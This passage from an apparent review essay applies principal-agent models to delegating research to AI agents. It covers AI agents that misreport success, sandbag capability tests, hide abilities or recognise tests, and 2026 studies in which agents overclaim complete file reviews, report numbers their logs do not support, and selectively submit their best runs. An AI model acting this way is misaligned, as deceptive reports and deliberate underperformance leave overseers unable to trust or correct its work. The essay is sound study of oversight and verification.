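Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of an AI system's preferences. On the literal reading, the preferences are the rewards that developers used in training. Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then reward the kinds of answers they want, and it is hard to tell what goals this process produces. The paper assumes that the system is still optimising for something and treats the principal's uncertainty about what as part of her problem.

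On the other reading, preferences only summarise behaviour. If somebody chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, economists can describe her as maximising utility without knowing anything about her thoughts. The same description fits an AI system whose choices are coherent and stable. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent.

The truth-telling condition predicts a false claim from any agent that chooses as if it valued success at 8, whether or not the agent understands its situation. Bergemann and colleagues describe two ways such behaviour could arise. The system might work out how its report will affect what happens to it next, or training might produce the behaviour without any such understanding. If reviewers penalise the misreports they catch and reward the ones they miss, training favours systems that misreport when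 nobody is likely to check.

A harder objection is that an AI agent's choices may change with its surroundings. An agent that behaves as if *W* were 8 when its instructions mention a deadline, and 2 when they don't, has no single date from which the principal can believe it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, assume the agent consistently maximises expected utility, but concede that real AI systems may depend on context and have circular preferences. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that if broad delegation is hard to justify even for a rational agent the principal understands well, it must be harder still for an opaque one. This is a good argument for caution about delegation, but it doesn't help a principal who needs a value for *W* to calculate a date.

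Some evidence supports the objection. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) examines whether AI agents choose their statistical methods based on the results those methods give, and concludes that this depends on the model and the context. A principal should therefore estimate the bias of her particular agent under the particular instructions she gives it. Rewriting those instructions might also reduce the bias.

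### When the principal does not know the bias

Escobar and Zhang's principal knows how much her agent values success. Suppose instead that the research lead thinks *W* is equally likely to be 8 or 16, and has to pick one date from which to act on every claim of success. (The figures here are again illustrative calculations from their model.)

| She acts on claims from | *W* = 8 | *W* = 16 | Average |
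|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1.57 | 0.764 | 0.489 | 0.627 |
| Day 3.9 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| The right date for each agent | 0.764 | 0.650 | 0.707 |

She should wait until day 3.9, and no date in between is better. Day 1.57 is better only if she puts the chance of having the more biased agent below about 42%. Finding out which agent she had would gain her 0.057, more than twice what she would gain from being able to bind herself with either agent.

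She can't learn *W* by asking the agent. An agent with either value of *W* does at least as well when she starts acting on its claims earlier, because it can always wait before making a claim. A very biased agent would therefore say it was only mildly biased.

She may learn more by testing the agent's abilities. Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who knows neither what an AI system can do nor how biased it is. She evaluates the system, then decides which actions to permit. A pass is hard evidence of ability, but a capable system can fail on purpose (sandbagging).

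The value of the test depends on how capability and bias are related. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer does as well as if she had known both from the start. If more capable systems are more biased, testing first doesn't help, and she can do no better than offering every system the same set of permitted actions.

Suppose an agent has to choose how many processors to use for a trial. The right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the agent knows it. The principal's loss is the square of the error, and she can limit how many processors the agent may use. If the agent always wants 10 more than the right number, her best limit is 90. If it wants 30 more, her best limit is 70. Now suppose one agent can manage 100 processors and a weaker one can manage only 80.

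If the capable agent wants 10 too many and the weaker one 30 too many, the capable agent shows that it can manage 100 because this gets it the higher limit. The weaker agent cannot copy it. If the biases are reversed, the principal wants to limit the capable agent to 70 and let the weaker one use all 80 it can manage. The capable agent then hides its ability to get 80.

The same reasoning applies to dates. If the less biased agents are the ones that can pass a difficult test, the research lead can act on their claims from day 1.57 and make the others wait until day 3.9. If the more biased agents are the ones that can pass, they will fail on purpose so that she acts on their claims sooner.

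### Delegating despite imperfect alignment

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an extreme form of uncertainty about an AI system's goal. The system has either the same goal as the designer or exactly the opposite one, and she cannot tell which. It advises her on which patients need a risky treatment. She gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who does not, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. She knows from past data how many patients need the treatment. She can also let the system use further facts about the patients, but she does not know how those facts relate to whether a patient needs treatment.

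In one of their examples, 40% of patients need the treatment, and she lets the system use a fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the system tells her so, which gives her 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly those patients, but the system reports that nobody in it needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything she knows. She treats the larger group and loses 0.6 per patient. If the system couldn't use the fact, she would treat nobody and get 0. Letting the system use it is therefore worthwhile only if she gives the best case a weight of more than 60%.

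She can reduce the risk by limiting how many patients the advice can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the extra fact picks out only 1% of all patients, a hostile system can get at most that 1% treated wrongly. It cannot persuade her to treat the other 99%, because she knows only about a quarter of them need it. Similarly, the research lead could act on an early claim of success in one small project before changing how the whole team works.

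Escobar and Zhang's agent is credible when it reports failure. A hostile agent would not be credible even then, because it would report failure when the method worked. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems and repeated advice to later work, so their model gives no guidance on when to ask for reports.

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should hand over the decision itself. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and what it can do that she cannot. They prove that she should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if learning what the agent believes and wants would lead her to share its preferences. Few agents will meet that condition, but a much weaker one is enough for delegating one kind of decision.

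In the adoption example, at the starting belief of 0.5, an agent with *W* = 4 would wait for good news, as the research lead would. She could let it decide and get 0.80, as much as she would get from a perfectly aligned agent. If the starting belief were 0.6, the same agent would adopt the method at once, and she would get 0.80 instead of the 0.96 she would have got by waiting.

Herrmann and colleagues add that an agent's abilities change which decisions come up. An agent that can start large training runs will face choices about spending that the research lead would never have faced on her own. She therefore can't decide whether to delegate to the agent just from its good record on small questions.

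### What software makes easier

The research lead can keep a complete log of what her agent did and use a program to read some of it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) built a program that traces the numbers in AI-written papers to the agents' result files. It certifies a number only if the surrounding text points to the right result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications (92%).

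The program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and the annotators could trace most of the rest by hand. A principal could accept the certified numbers with little further checking and spend her time on the others, without assuming that the others are false. A simpler program that only checks whether each number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that the papers had attached to the wrong experiment, so it would be nearly useless for catching such errors.

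The principal can also run the same agent again under changed conditions, which is hard to do with an employee who remembers the first attempt. *Inference after coding agents* reports an experiment in which Claude repeated an analysis with the variable names, scales, years and proper nouns changed to hide where the data came from. Fudenberg and Liang describe a model by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which the principal mixes tests with real tasks, and the AI system has imperfect recall and does not know which is which. With enough tests, a misaligned system either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection.

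The research lead could usefully test the agent on a project whose answer she already knows. If she asked for a report on the first morning, before any trial could have finished, any claim of success would be false. She would learn little if the agent recognised the project as a test.

AI agents may also be cheaper to reward. Green and Taylor's principal pays for success out of the project's value, so she sets tight deadlines to limit what she owes. In one application, Bergemann and colleagues assume that a designer can raise an AI system's rewards without spending money. If rewards were free, the principal in the two-stage example could offer a very large one and set a very distant deadline. She would then get close to 6, the project's value if she did the work herself, compared with 1.63 under the paid contract.

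That gain depends on the agent pursuing the reward while it does the research, and on the reward measuring what she wants. If the reward depends on how successful the work looks to a reviewer, raising the reward gives the agent more reason to make a false claim.

### Reporting when only some claims can be verified

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) combines many of these features in a model that runs over several periods. In each period, the agent sends a report, may learn more, and then acts, possibly unobserved. Tian distinguishes verification, which limits the claims an agent can support, from monitoring, which produces evidence about the agent or its work. Verification is partial because, as in the model of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. The principal can respond to each report by changing what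 the agent may do next, for example by giving it more tools or computing time, and can therefore use future permissions to reward honest reports.

Tian studies how long the principal should restrict the agent because it knows something about itself that she does not. In a simple version, a fixed fraction of this private characteristic carries over from each period to the next. If the fraction is 0.8, the restriction due to private information falls to about a third of its original size after five periods. If it is 1, as it might be for a bias built into a language model's parameters, that restriction never shrinks. Hidden actions can also lead to a restriction, which need not shrink either. So Tian gives a reason to grant freedom in stages but does not find that freedom should always grow.

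The agent reports in every period, so the framework does not determine when to ask for a report. The main results concern what makes honesty possible, how much to permit and how to use the evidence. To use the model to decide when to ask, somebody would have to add a drawback to asking and work out when a report is worth it.

### What happened when agents did open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a task close to the research lead's. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble what it can handle. For each question, an agent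 based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the language model, and further credits for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the data and experiments were poorly motivated, the conclusions went beyond the evidence, the papers contributed little that was original, and the prose was unreadable.

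The worst decisions came early. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, concluded that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and spent the rest of its time supporting that conclusion. A reviewer called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. A principal who checked the work on the first day could have seen that the tests were too small to justify giving up.

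But feedback alone might not have been enough. The agents repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a different approach. If the research lead finds a problem like this, she probably has to tell the agent to start over. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether that would work.

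Unlike the two kinds of biased agent in the economic models, the research agents neither exaggerated their results nor tried to prolong the project. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better, although 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected selective reporting. Both agents gave up their more marketable claims when experiments failed. At the original deadline, they reported that their papers were still below the standard for acceptance and said what they would do with more time. Both finished with more than half of the language-model budget unspent, which is evidence that they were not trying to prolong the project.

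The agents gave up too easily. They were sincere, as far as anyone could tell, but their bad news was not conclusive, whereas bad news in Escobar and Zhang's model is. A research lead who heard "it doesn't work" on the first day would have needed to ask how the agent had tested it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. That agent showed the same weakness in research judgement, running experiments that were too small and reporting a negative result. But it managed its resources in the opposite way, spending its whole language-model budget in just over two days.

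### Scheduled meetings in Station

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested Station, a simulated research community with regular meetings. Six language-model agents choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick.

One agent serves as Supervisor and meets each of the others every 10 ticks, or every 20 for tenured agents. At each meeting, the agent says what it has done since the last one and what it plans to do before the next. The Supervisor checks that this fits the agent's approved proposal. It may not suggest research directions, and it must refuse almost any request to change direction within 60 ticks. Every 50 ticks, each agent must also assess its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert, which Du and Chung call Meta Reflection.

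Du and Chung gave Station the research questions of three published papers and withheld the findings. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for one other system and 14.4% to 20.6% for versions of another. Station differs from these systems in many ways, so the comparison does not show the effect of the meetings.

A second comparison comes closer. On one of the three questions, Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection, and the share of findings that the agents rediscovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The average project also shortened from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. But because they removed both at once, the drop could be due to losing the meetings, the 60-tick commitment or the self-assessments. They also ran each version only three times. The comparison cannot show whether meetings every 10 ticks are better than meetings every 30, or better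 than none.

The longer projects suggest that the commitment mattered. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. A rule against early changes of direction could have helped them, but it could also have kept them on the weak ideas they chose afterwards. A supervisor that only enforces commitment therefore cannot replace a principal who can recognise a bad direction.

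### How accurately agents describe their work

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' reports with what the agents did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve language models to review collections of files and explain how they did it. The tasks included checking mathematical proofs and looking for security flaws in code. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent, or any helper it had started, saw at least one line found only in that file.

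Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The researchers had also planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

A principal learns very little from a report of no gap. If every agent that covered all the files reported no gap, such a report should raise her belief that the review was complete only from 32% to 37%. Smyth and colleagues tested file reviews, which are simpler than research, but research agents also have to read and summarise files.

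Full research projects show a similar gap. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the original scientists had proposed. The instructions required every number to match the agents' logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed an AI judge's integrity check. The most common reasons were claims of work the agents had not done and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

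Only three agents passed the integrity check on any paper. GPT-6 Astra passed it 11 times out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol six times and Claude Opus 5.5 four times. If stronger agents generally report more accurately, the research lead could use ability tests to decide which agents to believe early, as in the favourable case of Bergemann and colleagues. But this evidence is weak because GPT-6 Astra was the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another developer regrade 30 of the submissions, it ranked the developers' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reports at every level of capability.

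Demanding evidence seems to help. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the claims could be verified. The gap between claims and verified results closed only when the system required verification before accepting a result.

### Mistakes or strategy

A false report can come from a mistake or from something like a motive, and studies of AI agents rarely separate the two. Smyth and colleagues deliberately infer nothing about intent and check only whether the agent did what it reported.

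Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from the papers that Lee and colleagues collected. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and a minority had no source at all. The AI judge almost never found overt cheating, such as results written directly into the code. The unsupported numbers therefore look more like the result of careless record-keeping than of fabrication.

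But an agent can also choose the wrong run because it gives a better number. One way to tell is to check whether the misplaced numbers make the paper's results look better than the correct ones would have. Careless errors should make results look worse about as often as better.

Other evidence is mixed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a 2026 case study, *InnovationEval*, in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection. This behaviour is consistent with an agent that prefers to look successful.

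*Position* (2026) describes errors that are harder to explain as strategy. Fifteen agents had to find a measurement that would tell different particles apart, and four of them proposed or calculated one and defended it with physics that their own data contradicted. One agent rejected a false assumption the researchers had planted, then supported its preferred measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted. An agent that wanted to deceive would have had little reason to include those tables.

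The difference affects when the research lead can believe a claim. Suppose the agent shares her goals but mistakenly claims success 10% of the time when it has no result. If its only report comes on day 4 and claims success, she should be 92% confident that the method works. The same claim from the biased agent left her only 60% confident. If the error-prone agent makes its claim on day 1 instead, her confidence should be 81%. Early claims deserve less trust even from an unbiased agent, because it has had less time to find genuine good news.

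The prospect of another report can make a biased agent honest, but a careless agent may repeat its mistake in the second report. The person supervising a careless agent may do better to rerun the decisive trial.

None of these studies varied the date of a report from an agent with a known bias. Most looked at a single report at the end. Luo and Ding varied the dates of reviews, but their agent was trying to produce what the reviewer wanted.

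An experimenter could test the theory with a simulated version of the adoption example. A program would decide whether the method works and send the agent good or bad news at the rates in the example, so the experimenter would always know what the agent knew. The experimenter would tell the agent that success is worth 8 to it and how quickly that value falls. This would show whether agents respond to stated incentives, but not what they value without being told. If they respond as Escobar and Zhang's model predicts, an agent with no news on day 2.5 should claim success if the next report is two days away, but admit it has no news if the next report is one day away. Honest mistakes should be equally common in both cases.
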